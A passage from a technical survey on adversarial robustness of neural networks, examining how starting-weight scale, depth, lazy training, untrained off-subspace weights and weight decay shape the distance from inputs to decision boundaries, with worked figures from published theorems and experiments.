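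The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, with or without strides. Average pooling is an exception, because its weights are constants and don't follow the He rule. Each pooling step over $a$ inputs divides the gradient's length by $\sqrt a$, so pooling over two-by-two blocks halves it. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections either, although the authors expect the principle to extend to them.

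Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also describe an early form of the trade-off between trainability and robustness. They write that smaller initial weights would shrink the gradient, but would also make the signal vanish and deep networks impossible to train. They also note that rescaling all the weights changes the loss without changing any classification. Their $\sqrt d$ law therefore applies to the loss, and a claim about predictions would have to be based on the distance to the decision boundary.

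### How far the boundary is from a typical input

Consider a network with one output, whose sign decides between two classes. Without biases, $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$ holds exactly. In a ReLU network with independent Gaussian weights, the gradient at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction, as Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, show. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so the score is small compared with the gradient. If the network were linear near $x$, the distance to the boundary would be

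$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert} \approx \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,|Z|,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal random number. The variance of the weights cancels, and neither width nor depth appears.

An image of 784 pixels, scaled so that a typical pixel has size 1, has Euclidean length $\sqrt{784} = 28$. For half of all random networks, the estimated distance is below 0.67, or 2.4 per cent of the image's length. For 95 per cent, it is below 1.96, or 7 per cent. A change of length 0.67, spread over the whole image, alters a typical pixel by about 0.024. Noise in a random direction would have to be about 28 times as long to move the score as far, which makes it comparable in length to the image. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, the median distance is 0.17 per cent of the image's length.

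ReLUs switch on and off as the input moves, so the gradient could change direction before the score reaches zero, which would make this estimate fail. Since 2020, a series of theorems has ruled out this failure under progressively weaker assumptions.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first of these results, for networks whose layers are each much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that reduces the dimension this strongly can produce every direction in its output space from inputs of moderate size, even after the ReLUs remove many of its columns. The gradient therefore can't become small anywhere near $x$, so an attacker who keeps following it must cross the decision boundary within a distance of $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds with high probability for any fixed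 input, and so for most inputs from any distribution. They conjectured that the narrowing was unnecessary.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, removed this restriction for networks with a single hidden layer. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, both the score and the gradient's length are of order one. With a smooth activation function, the second derivative is only of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient hardly changes over a step of constant length, and one step is enough to find an adversarial example. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so for ReLU networks they bounded the change in the gradient directly. For these networks, a single direction that depends on the weights but not on the image would also work for the attack. This may be related to the "universal" perturbations found for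 trained networks.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to ReLU networks of any constant depth. Their proof splits the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than everything before them, and shows that the gradient stays almost constant in a ball around the input. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, then dropped the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Their proof only has to show that the network is close to linear along the gradient, not in every direction. Computing the score and gradient at one input reveals only a small part of each weight matrix, and the rest stays random, so they can work out how the score at the attacked input is distributed. Their result also covers networks of infinite width, whereas the earlier limits left open whether extremely wide networks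 might not be vulnerable.

The most recent extension, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), uses geometry instead of gradients. Rotating the input does not change the distribution of a random network's outputs. If a network's output is positive for a sizeable share of the rotated copies of an input and negative for another sizeable share, nearly all the copies lie close to the boundary between the two signs, just as nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. For odd activation functions such as tanh, where $\phi(-h) = -\phi(h)$, the output is positive for exactly half the copies and negative for the other half. The argument works whatever follows the first layer.

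In the table, $d$ is the input dimension, except in Daniely's two results, where it is the number of channels at each input position.

| Result | Activation | Depth | Width | How to find the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | constant | each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | follow the gradient |
| Bubeck and colleagues | smooth | one hidden layer | less than exponential in $d$ | one gradient step |
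| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | one hidden layer | from order $d\log^2 d$ to about $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | constant | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | one gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | almost any | constant | all widths grow, at any rate | one gradient step |
| Daniely | ReLU, convolutional | constant | channels outgrow the logarithm of the input size | existence only |
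| Daniely | odd, convolutional first layer | any | any | existence only |

The convolutional results guarantee that an adversarial perturbation of relative size about $1/\sqrt d$ exists, where $d$ is the number of channels. A greyscale image has one channel and a colour image three, so this bound is too large to be useful at the input of a normal image classifier.

The theorems for fully connected networks are asymptotic, and 784 dimensions may be far too few for them to apply. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least $(C\ell\log d_{\max})^{240\ell}$ units, where $\ell$ is the number of hidden layers, $d_{\max}$ the largest width and $C$ a constant. With one hidden layer, a largest width of 1,000 and $C = 1$, this is more than $10^{200}$ units. Experiments give the linear estimate more support. Bubeck and colleagues attacked random ReLU networks with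 a single gradient step. In networks with one hidden layer, this flipped the sign of the output for every sample once the input dimension and the width were both above 50. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers, at somewhat larger dimensions and widths. So for a random network of moderate depth and a 784-pixel image, a distance of a few per cent is probably about right.

### Depth matters little at the start

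All of the one-step theorems assume constant depth, and some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues show that a sufficiently wide random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ layers computes a nearly constant function on the unit sphere with probability at least 0.9, because each ReLU layer slightly reduces the angle between any two inputs. When this happens, the network gives every input the same sign, so no adversarial examples exist.

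This result has little bearing on real networks, since for 784 pixels $d^3$ is about 480 million layers. The same paper's formula for angles implies that two inputs that differ by 3.6 per cent of their length move only about 4 per cent closer together over 10 wide layers, and 27 per cent over 100. A network whose output does not depend on its input is also useless as a classifier. Montanari and Wu point out that a very deep network that outputs each sign for a substantial share of inputs would again have adversarial examples, by the same kind of geometric argument as Daniely's.

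They add that the random function becomes rougher with depth, so a single gradient step would probably be less likely to find those examples. The gradient in a very deep network is still large compared with the score, since the linear estimate doesn't depend on depth. But the gradient changes direction over such short distances that a step along it achieves little. A failed attack on a deep random network is therefore poor evidence that the network is robust.

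The theorems about single inputs leave open whether depth creates a few inputs with extreme sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant covers these, since it takes the worst case over all inputs. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined it up to a constant factor for wide networks with He-type weights and zero biases. Their first layer has a different variance from the usual He rule. After conversion to the usual rule, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a network with $L$ hidden layers and one output is of order

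$$\sqrt{\ln(eL)} = \sqrt{1+\ln L}.$$

This is 1.8 for 10 hidden layers and 2.4 for 100, so ten times the depth raises it by 30 per cent. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* gave an earlier upper bound that also allows biases but contains a factor of $(3\sqrt2)^L$, about 1.9 million at 10 layers. For very wide networks with zero biases, other researchers had already replaced that factor with one of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$ at width $N$. The bound of Dirksen and colleagues does not grow with width, and it has a matching lower bound, so the slow growth with depth is not an artefact of the proof.

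The typical length of the gradient at any single input does not grow with depth. The logarithm appears only in the maximum over all inputs, plausibly because a deeper network has more distinct gradients, and the largest of many random values grows slowly with their number.

For attacks that may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the corresponding constant is of order $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same $\sqrt d$ at a single input. Taking the worst input instead adds only a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which grows slowly with $L$.

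This is consistent with Pennington and colleagues' formula for the largest singular value, which gives a 16-fold stretch at 50 layers, because the formula applies to networks with as many outputs as hidden units. A single score depends on the last hidden layer through one random direction, which barely overlaps with the few directions that the network stretches most.

The distance from an input $x$ to the boundary is at least $|f(x)|$ divided by the Lipschitz constant. For an input of length $\sqrt d$ with a score of typical size, this lower bound is of order $1/\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, while the one-step attacks succeed at a distance of order one. The distance to the boundary is therefore about $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, and even $L = 100$ layers could reduce it only by a small factor.

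This weakens the claim that depth hurts robustness under He initialisation, at least for the starting weights. It does not contradict Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues, where the growth with depth comes entirely from the doubtful training term, but any harm from depth then has to arise during training.

Two conditions limit the result. The width must be at least of order $dL^6\ln(eL)$, which for 784 pixels and 10 hidden layers is about 2.6 billion if the hidden constant is one. The biases must also be zero, and training moves them away from zero. For random biases from a fixed, well-behaved distribution, Dirksen and colleagues give an upper bound that grows like $\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N}$ at width $N$. The lower bound is the same as before, so the true growth with depth could be faster than that lower bound.

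### Inputs that a balanced average can hide

Networks of realistic width are much less uniform than this limit. A finite-time Lyapunov exponent is a way to see it. The idea comes from the study of chaotic systems, where it measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate over a limited time. In a network, layers play the role of time steps, and the largest exponent at an input $x$ is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L}\ln \sigma_{\max}\big(J(x)\big),$$

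where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian and $L$ here counts all the layers. If $\lambda(x)$ is positive, the network amplifies some small change to $x$, by a factor of $e^{L\lambda(x)}$.

Critical initialisation sets the average squared stretch to one, but a few large values can dominate this average. Suppose a 50-layer network with one output halves the small input change that most affects the output at 99 per cent of inputs, and amplifies it 8.7-fold at the other 1 per cent. The average squared stretch is still one, but the exponents differ between the two groups, at $-0.014$ for most inputs and $+0.043$ for the rare ones.

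Random ReLU networks show a milder version of this. In a fixed direction at a fixed input, the logarithm of the squared stretch is a sum of one random term per layer. With He weights and width $m$, each term has a mean of about $-5/(2m)$ and a variance of about $5/m$. The stretch is roughly log-normal, in line with a limit theorem that *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* mentions. At width 100 and 50 layers, the median stretch is 0.53, but about one draw in 40 exceeds 2.5. At width 1,000, the median is 0.94 and about one draw in 40 exceeds 1.5, so the spread shrinks as networks get wider. These figures describe different draws of the weights at one input. Within a single network, the stretch also varies between inputs, because different inputs activate different units.

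Strong amplification does not by itself bring the boundary closer in an untrained network. The gradient's direction is uniformly random whatever its length, and the ratio of the score to the gradient's length depends only on that direction, so an unusually long gradient tends to come with an unusually large score. Training can break this link by pushing the scores of training images towards particular values. Extra amplification at such an image then reduces its distance to the boundary.

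### Random and trained networks compared

Some of the pattern seen at initialisation persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Copying pixels adds no information, and a classifier that first shrank the images to 32 pixels per side would be no more vulnerable at the larger sizes. Yet after ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew linearly with $\sqrt d$ and vulnerability increased, while accuracy stayed the same. Adversarial training with PGD reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy then began to fall.

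The growth after training matches the prediction for random weights, but this does not prove that the starting weights caused it, because the experiment varied the image size and not the initialisation. The gap between gradients on test and training images also grew with $\sqrt d$, so the paper suggests that networks may fall back on their initial gradient properties away from the training images.

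Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 units in each hidden layer, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They first scaled every image to length 28, as in the 784-pixel example. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. The linear estimate for random weights has a median of 0.67, so the trained networks were vulnerable on a similar scale, though perhaps somewhat less vulnerable. The comparison is rough because gradient descent does not necessarily find the nearest adversarial example.

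Training also adds vulnerability. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, networks became more vulnerable late in training, so the starting weights can't fully explain their vulnerability.

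## Starting weights that training never changes

The scale of the starting weights does not affect the robustness of an untrained, bias-free ReLU network. It can matter after training, because parts of the weights may never receive a gradient and so keep their original scale. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, by Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi, analyses how this affects robustness.

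Suppose the top left pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image. A weight from this pixel to a first-layer unit always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the loss and its gradient is zero. The weight therefore keeps its random starting value throughout training. This makes no difference on ordinary images, but an attacker who brightens the pixel sends a random signal into the network.

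The same holds for any direction in which the data never vary. For a first-layer unit with weight vector $w_i$, the gradient of the loss on an image $x$ is

$$\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L} = c_i(x)\,x,$$

where the number $c_i(x)$ depends on the loss, the unit's output weight and whether its ReLU is on. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds multiples of training images to $w_i$. If all the images lie in a linear subspace $P$, so do the steps, and the part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$ never moves. This is true of both full and stochastic gradient descent, for any number of steps. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, so their steps can leave $P$ and the argument doesn't cover them.)

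### How sensitive the trained network stays

The theory concerns a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $m$ units and a single output,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x),$$

whose sign decides between two classes. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$ with random signs, and training changes only the first layer. The first-layer weights start as Gaussians with standard deviation $\beta$. The standard choice in the paper is $\beta=1/\sqrt d$, which is LeCun's rule.

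Let $P$ have dimension $p$, and let $k$ be the number of hidden units that are active at an image $x$ in $P$. The part of the input gradient orthogonal to $P$, written $g_\perp$, is the sum of the orthogonal parts of those $k$ units' weights, each multiplied by its $u_i$. Training influences which units are active at $x$, so it might seem to select units whose orthogonal parts add up in some special way. It can't, because the orthogonal parts affect neither the training nor any unit's response to $x$. Even in the trained network, $g_\perp$ is a sum of $k$ independent Gaussian vectors, with a typical length of $\beta\sqrt{k(d-p)/m}$. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi prove bounds a factor of $\sqrt2$ either side of this:

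$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{k(d-p)}{2m}}\;\le\;\lVert g_\perp\rVert\;\le\;\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k(d-p)}{m}}.$$

Each bound fails with probability at most $e^{-(d-p)/16}$.

With 784 inputs, 32-dimensional data and half of the units active, 752 directions are orthogonal to the data, and the chance that either bound fails is below $10^{-20}$. The next table compares LeCun's rule with the paper's smaller proposed standard deviation, $1/(d\sqrt2)$. The last column estimates the distance to the decision boundary for an attacker who moves only orthogonally to the data, calculated as a score of 1 divided by the typical gradient.

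| Standard deviation $\beta$ | Lower bound | Typical $\lVert g_\perp\rVert$ | Upper bound | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt d = 0.036$ | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| $1/(d\sqrt2) = 0.0009$ | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 57 |

For an image of length 28, as in the earlier examples, a change of about 5 per cent of that length would flip the prediction under LeCun's rule. With the smaller weights, the change would have to be twice as long as the image.

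He initialisation would raise the gradients in the first row by a factor of $\sqrt2$. This difference between the two rules would remain after training, but it is small compared with the exponential gap in the bounds of Zhu and colleagues.

### One direction that fools the network everywhere

A large gradient at $x$ doesn't prove that the boundary is close, so the paper also constructs an adversarial perturbation explicitly. Write $\hat w_i$ for the orthogonal part of $w_i$ and $y=\pm1$ for the class that the network predicts. The perturbation is

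$$z=-y\,\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{sign}(u_i)\,\hat w_i,$$

with $\alpha$ a positive number that grows with the size of the score. The direction is the same for every image in a class, and reversed for the other class.

Consider an image with a positive score. Adding $z$ changes the input to unit $i$ by $\hat w_i\cdot z$. One term of this product comes from the unit's own weights and has size about $\alpha(d-p)/d$. The terms from all the other units partly cancel, and add up to only about $\alpha\sqrt{m(d-p)}/d$. If there are many more orthogonal directions than hidden units, the unit's own term wins. So $z$ raises the input to every unit with a negative output weight and lowers it for every unit with a positive one. The positive units then cannot increase the score, while each negative unit that was already active reduces it, and a large enough $\alpha$ makes the score negative. (The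 gradient would be a more obvious direction to follow, but it contains only the active units, and the proof could not then stop inactive units from switching on and interfering.)

This theorem is of very little use at realistic sizes. It requires $d-p\ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which allows at most three hidden units in the example. Even without that condition, if a quarter of all the units are active and oppose the predicted class, the guaranteed perturbation has a norm of up to 46 times the score. For a score of 1, that bound is larger than the norm of the image.

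The estimate of 1.4 in the table is probably closer to the truth, at least for wide networks. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) studies the same setting with a smooth activation function whose slope never gets close to zero. It proves that the orthogonal gradient hardly changes over orthogonal steps much shorter than $\sqrt d$, provided the width is at least of the order of the number of orthogonal directions. The network is then nearly linear along such a step, so dividing the score by the gradient gives a fair estimate of the distance. The result is again for the limit of high dimension.

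### Experiments with smaller starting weights

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi first plotted decision boundaries for toy datasets. One had seven points on a line in the plane, and another had 25 points on a flat grid in three dimensions. The networks had biases and all their layers were trainable, so the experiments cover cases that the theory does not. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the boundary passed close to the data in the orthogonal direction. When they divided the starting weights by three, the boundary was much further away. A five-layer network trained on the seven points showed the same pattern.

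They then trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets with 784 inputs. One contained random points on a sphere inside a 28-dimensional subspace, and the other contained MNIST digits projected onto their 32 leading principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. They divided the first layer's starting weights by a range of factors and left the other layers at the standard scale. After training, they attacked 200 randomly chosen points with PGD and recorded how large a change each attack needed. They restricted some attacks to the data subspace and others to directions orthogonal to it, and let the rest change the points in any direction.

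Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the adversarial distance for orthogonal and unrestricted attacks. They made almost no difference for attacks within the subspace, where training sets the weights. Because an unrestricted attacker can stay within the subspace, the distance there limits how much robustness smaller starting weights can add. These results come from measuring adversarial distance in trained networks, which Zhu and colleagues did not do when they compared LeCun and He initialisation. However, projecting MNIST onto 32 components makes the theory's main assumption exactly true.

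### Weight decay and the cost in training

Weight decay, or $L_2$ regularisation, adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. With a step size of $\eta$, each step multiplies the orthogonal parts by $1-\eta\lambda$, and nothing reverses the shrinkage. After $T$ steps they are as large as if they had started smaller by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ and trained without weight decay. With $\eta=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.005$, as in one of the toy experiments, shrinking the weights from the first row of the table to the second would take about 37,000 steps. In the toy experiments, weight decay moved the boundary away from the data much as smaller starting weights did.

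This matters for the supposed trade-off because a network with weight decay can start from weights of the usual size, with healthy signals and gradients, and lose the unwanted sensitivity later. However, in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, He, Tsai and Ward (2022) found that weight decay in a small regression problem reduced variation off the subspace but raised both training and test loss. Weight decay may also create vulnerability in another way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that, in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay squeezed the internal representations into fewer dimensions and increased the overlap between features, which the paper links to adversarial examples.

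It is less clear how small starting weights affect training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi trained their toy networks until they reached a fixed margin, but they don't report how many steps this took. In three of the four toy set-ups, the networks with smaller starting weights used learning rates two, three and ten times as large as the default networks. This may mean that they were slower to train at the original rate, but the paper doesn't compare speeds. It therefore gives evidence that smaller starting weights improve robustness, but not that they make networks harder to train.

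In the idealised setting, there doesn't have to be a trade-off between trainability and robustness. The orthogonal parts of the weights have no effect on the loss, so setting them to zero at the start would leave every training step unchanged and remove the off-subspace gradient. Training can suffer only if someone shrinks the whole first layer, including the parts that the network uses to learn.

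### Data that almost fill a subspace

Real images vary at least a little in most directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi calculate that 86 principal components hold 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, and 153 hold 95 per cent. The other 631 directions hold only 5 per cent, but few of them have no variance at all. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, 98 components hold 90 per cent of the variance and 216 hold 95 per cent.

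He, Tsai and Ward found that in deep linear networks, if the data have a small standard deviation $\sigma$ in the off-subspace directions, the weights there do train, but the time needed grows like $1/\sigma^2$. An average direction among MNIST's last 631 has about 1/130 of the variance of one among the first 86, so by this rule its weights would take about 130 times as long to train. After a normal training run, many of these weights could still be near their starting values.

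Training for longer may not help. With $N$ training examples, the off-subspace weights that fit the data best can be as large as order $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, because the network fits the labels using tiny chance variations. He, Tsai and Ward suggest stopping early in such cases.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the mechanism disappears once training converges. Under the logistic loss, the weights that fit the data keep growing forever, so the fixed orthogonal parts shrink towards zero as a share of the total. This is correct, but the convergence is extremely slow. The gradient of the logistic loss falls roughly like $e^{-s}$ as the score $s$ rises, so raising a score from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5, yet only doubles the orthogonal distance. Haldar and colleagues accept that the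 starting weights still matter in practice, where training is always finite.

Their second objection is more serious. They model the data as several clusters, each shifted off the shared subspace by its own random offset. The offsets help identify the cluster, and therefore the label, so training makes the network sensitive in these directions whatever the starting weights. In simulations with 1,000 points and a two-layer network of width 2,000, smaller starting weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. Small starting weights can only help in directions that carry no useful information about the label, and it isn't clear how many such directions real images have.

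*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that adversarial perturbations mostly avoid the top principal components, as the untrained-weights explanation predicts. But individual middle components appear to contribute more to the perturbations than the lowest ones do. If leftover starting weights were the main cause, the lowest components should contribute at least as much, since training affects them least. So leftover starting weights are probably only part of the explanation for ordinary image classifiers.

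### Deeper networks and curved data

The first-layer argument holds whatever layers follow. He, Tsai and Ward had already proved in 2022 that first-layer weights orthogonal to the data subspace stay fixed in ReLU networks of any depth. Their bound on the resulting change in the output multiplies the contribution of these weights by the squared spectral norms of the later trained layers. Narrow later layers do not necessarily filter the signal out, because without off-subspace training examples the loss does not penalise them for passing it on.

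They illustrated this with an MNIST classifier that had 98.14 per cent test accuracy. They altered its first-layer weights in the direction in which the images vary least. The output for an unmodified image of a 2 stayed the same, but changed when they also shifted the image in that direction.

In deep networks, the later layers can also undo the benefit of small starting weights. He, Tsai and Ward show that if a deep linear network's response to the data starts in roughly the right direction but too weak, training strengthens both that response and the off-subspace response. Something similar may well happen in a deep ReLU network with LeCun initialisation, since training has to enlarge its scores too.

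Curved data are a bigger problem for the theory. A circle is a one-dimensional curve, but its points span the whole plane, so a network trained on them has no first-layer weights that gradient descent leaves unchanged. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi pose the extension to curved surfaces as an open problem. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem that the values of a smooth function on such a surface do not constrain its derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Many functions can therefore fit the same data but differ greatly in their robustness off the surface. In practice, the network's capacity, the optimiser and any regularisation narrow the choice, and the perpendicular derivatives of trained networks were far from arbitrary in the paper's experiments. It is unknown whether the starting weights still have a lasting influence on these derivatives.

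## Large starting weights and nearly linear training

Large starting weights can also keep their influence in a wide network, because training fits the data without moving any weight very far. Gradient descent provably reaches a low loss in such networks, but the trained network keeps most of the sensitivity of the random network it started from. Smaller starting weights have to move much further, which seems to help robustness but doesn't guarantee it.

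### How scale selects lazy training or feature learning

Let $\theta$ stand for all of a network's weights and $\theta_0$ for their starting values. As long as the weights stay close to $\theta_0$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although it is still a nonlinear function of the input $x$. Let $\mathbf f$ be the vector of outputs on the training examples and $\mathbf y$ the vector of labels. Under the squared loss, gradient descent with very small steps then follows

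$$\frac{d\mathbf f}{dt}=K(\mathbf y-\mathbf f),$$

where the entry of $K$ for two examples is the dot product of their weight gradients. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel. If it stays constant and its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is positive, the distance between outputs and labels shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Gradient descent then can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

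Whether training is lazy depends on the scale of the output. If a network's output is multiplied by a large number $\tau$, the weights need to move only about $1/\tau$ as far to change the output by a given amount, so the output's gradients with respect to the weights hardly change. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier result by Chizat and colleagues that any network whose output starts at zero becomes lazy as $\tau$ goes to infinity. Chizat and colleagues also noted that networks scaled this way often have a higher test error.

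In a ReLU network without biases, larger weights act like an output multiplier, so a deep LeCun network should train less lazily than a He network of the same width. Zhu and colleagues treat both networks as lazy in their Theorem 1.

The relative scale of the layers' starting weights matters too. Kunin and colleagues trained wide two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one. Training was lazy when the overall scale was large, but at a small overall scale the result depended on which layer started with larger weights. The first-layer weight vectors turned to line up with those of the narrow network, which is feature learning, when the output weights were larger, but not when the first-layer weights were. The gradient for a first-layer vector is proportional to its output weight, so a large output weight can turn a small vector quickly.

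### One gradient step against lazily trained networks

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that lazy training preserves the vulnerability of random networks. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}a_s\max(0,\,w_s\cdot x),$$

with fixed output weights $a_s=\pm1$ and inputs of length one. The first-layer vectors $w_s$ start as standard Gaussians, so each has a length of about $\sqrt d$. The lazy regime is the set of networks in which no $w_s$ has moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its start, for some constant $C_0$. This is enough movement to learn something, because $m$ contributions of size $1/\sqrt m\times C_0/\sqrt m$ can add up to a change of $C_0$ in the score. With $C_0=10$, 1,000 hidden units and 784 inputs, the limit is 0.32 for vectors of length 28, or about 1 per cent.

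For a fixed input and random starting weights, the theorem shows that, with high probability, a single step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ along the input gradient changes the prediction of every network in the lazy regime. Because the result covers all these networks at once, it holds for any training method, including adversarial training, that keeps the weights within the limit. It follows that, for any data distribution on the unit sphere, every lazily trained network has a robust error of at least 90 per cent, with high probability over the starting weights.

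The proof compares the network's score with its input gradient. A random network's score is of order one, and lazy training changes it by at most $C_0$, which can be enough to fit the labels. The random network's gradient has a length of order $\sqrt d$. Training can change this gradient by moving the weights or by switching hidden units on or off. Moving the weights adds only a constant, and only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units can switch, so the gradient keeps a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$. The gradient also changes by much less than $\sqrt d$ over a step of length $1/\sqrt d$, so the network is nearly linear along the attack. A step of length $c/\sqrt d$ therefore lowers the score by an amount proportional to $c$, and a moderate constant $c$ is enough to bring it below zero.

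The theorem requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$. For 784 inputs, with the hidden constants set to one, the lower limit is 8.8 million and the upper limit is 141, so no width qualifies. The upper limit does not exceed the lower one until there are about three million inputs.

The experiments are more informative at ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks of this kind to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using images of 25 to 784 pixels and widths from 1,000 to 100,000. They stopped training as soon as any unit left the lazy regime, but test error was still below 1 per cent. The smallest change along the gradient that flipped a prediction, relative to the image's length, fell roughly as $1/\sqrt d$, as predicted.

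When the weights could move further, the input gradients became larger, but so did the input changes needed to flip a prediction. The scores must therefore have grown faster than the gradients. Longer training may explain part of this, since a looser limit on weight movement also lets training run longer.

They then ran adversarial training with PGD on images scaled to length one, and after each step they pulled the weights back to within a fixed distance of their starting values. At width 1,000 and a distance limit of 0.32, robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero once the attack size exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$, or 0.18 for 784 pixels. In a second test, they fixed the attack size at 0.2 and varied the distance limit. Robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero below a limit of about $25/\sqrt m$, and just above it the networks withstood every PGD attack.

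They conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. At width 1,000, however, $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, which is 2.8 per cent of the length of a starting weight vector. It is also of order $1/\sqrt m$, so these robust networks still count as lazy under the paper's definition, with a larger $C_0$. This is consistent with the theorem, because a larger $C_0$ allows larger scores, and the attack that the theorem guarantees may then have to be longer. The experiment therefore suggests that robustness improves gradually as the weights move further, not suddenly when training stops being lazy.

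The one-step argument probably does not carry over to large trained networks. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how far an image's pixels can change before a linear prediction of the network's response breaks down. In untrained networks, the median distance was 0.26 grey levels for ResNet-50, 6.9 for the vision transformer ViT-S/16 and 13.2 for the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. After training, it was between 0.12 and 0.16 for all three, so the fifty-fold difference between architectures almost disappeared. An attack of several grey levels therefore goes far beyond the range in which one gradient describes a trained network.

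### Test error and sensitivity with quadratic targets

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, derived exact formulas for a regression problem in which the network has to learn a quadratic function $f_\star(x)=x^\top Bx+b_0$ from standard Gaussian inputs, where $B$ has no negative eigenvalues. The training data are unlimited, and the width and the input dimension grow in proportion. Sensitivity is the mean squared length of the input gradient. They divide it by the sensitivity of the target function, and they divide the test error by that of a model that always predicts zero.

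In several settings, these two numbers add up to one:

- a two-layer network with a squared activation function, after full training of the first layer;
- a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained output layer, in the limit of very large width relative to the input dimension;
- linearised training of the first layer, if $B$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the model leaves out the function that the network computes at the start.

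So in these settings sensitivity has to increase whenever test error falls.

A quadratic function with matrix $A$ has variance $2\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ and mean squared gradient $4\lVert A\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. A fully trained network with $m$ hidden units learns the part of the target's matrix $B$ that corresponds to the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $B$. If this part makes up half of $\lVert B\rVert_F^2$, the network has half of the target's sensitivity and has removed half of the test error.

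This trade-off is weak, because the result does not show that accurate networks are more fragile than the task requires. A model that always predicts zero has no sensitivity but has learned nothing, while a perfect model is exactly as sensitive as the target.

Lazy, or linearised, training adds a learned correction to the random function that the network computes at the start. According to Theorem 6.2 of Dohmatob and Bietti, this initial function does not change the average test error, but its sensitivity adds to that of the trained model. If the starting weights are large compared with the target, the network would therefore be more fragile without being less accurate. The paper's simulations with 450 inputs match its formulas.

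However, the two halves of this theorem are hard to reconcile. In the paper's model, the learned correction can represent the initial function exactly, so it can also cancel that function. With unlimited data, the best correction cancels whatever part of the initial function does not help fit the target, because anything left over would raise the test error. The sum in the theorem is the result for the correction alone, before adding the initial function back.

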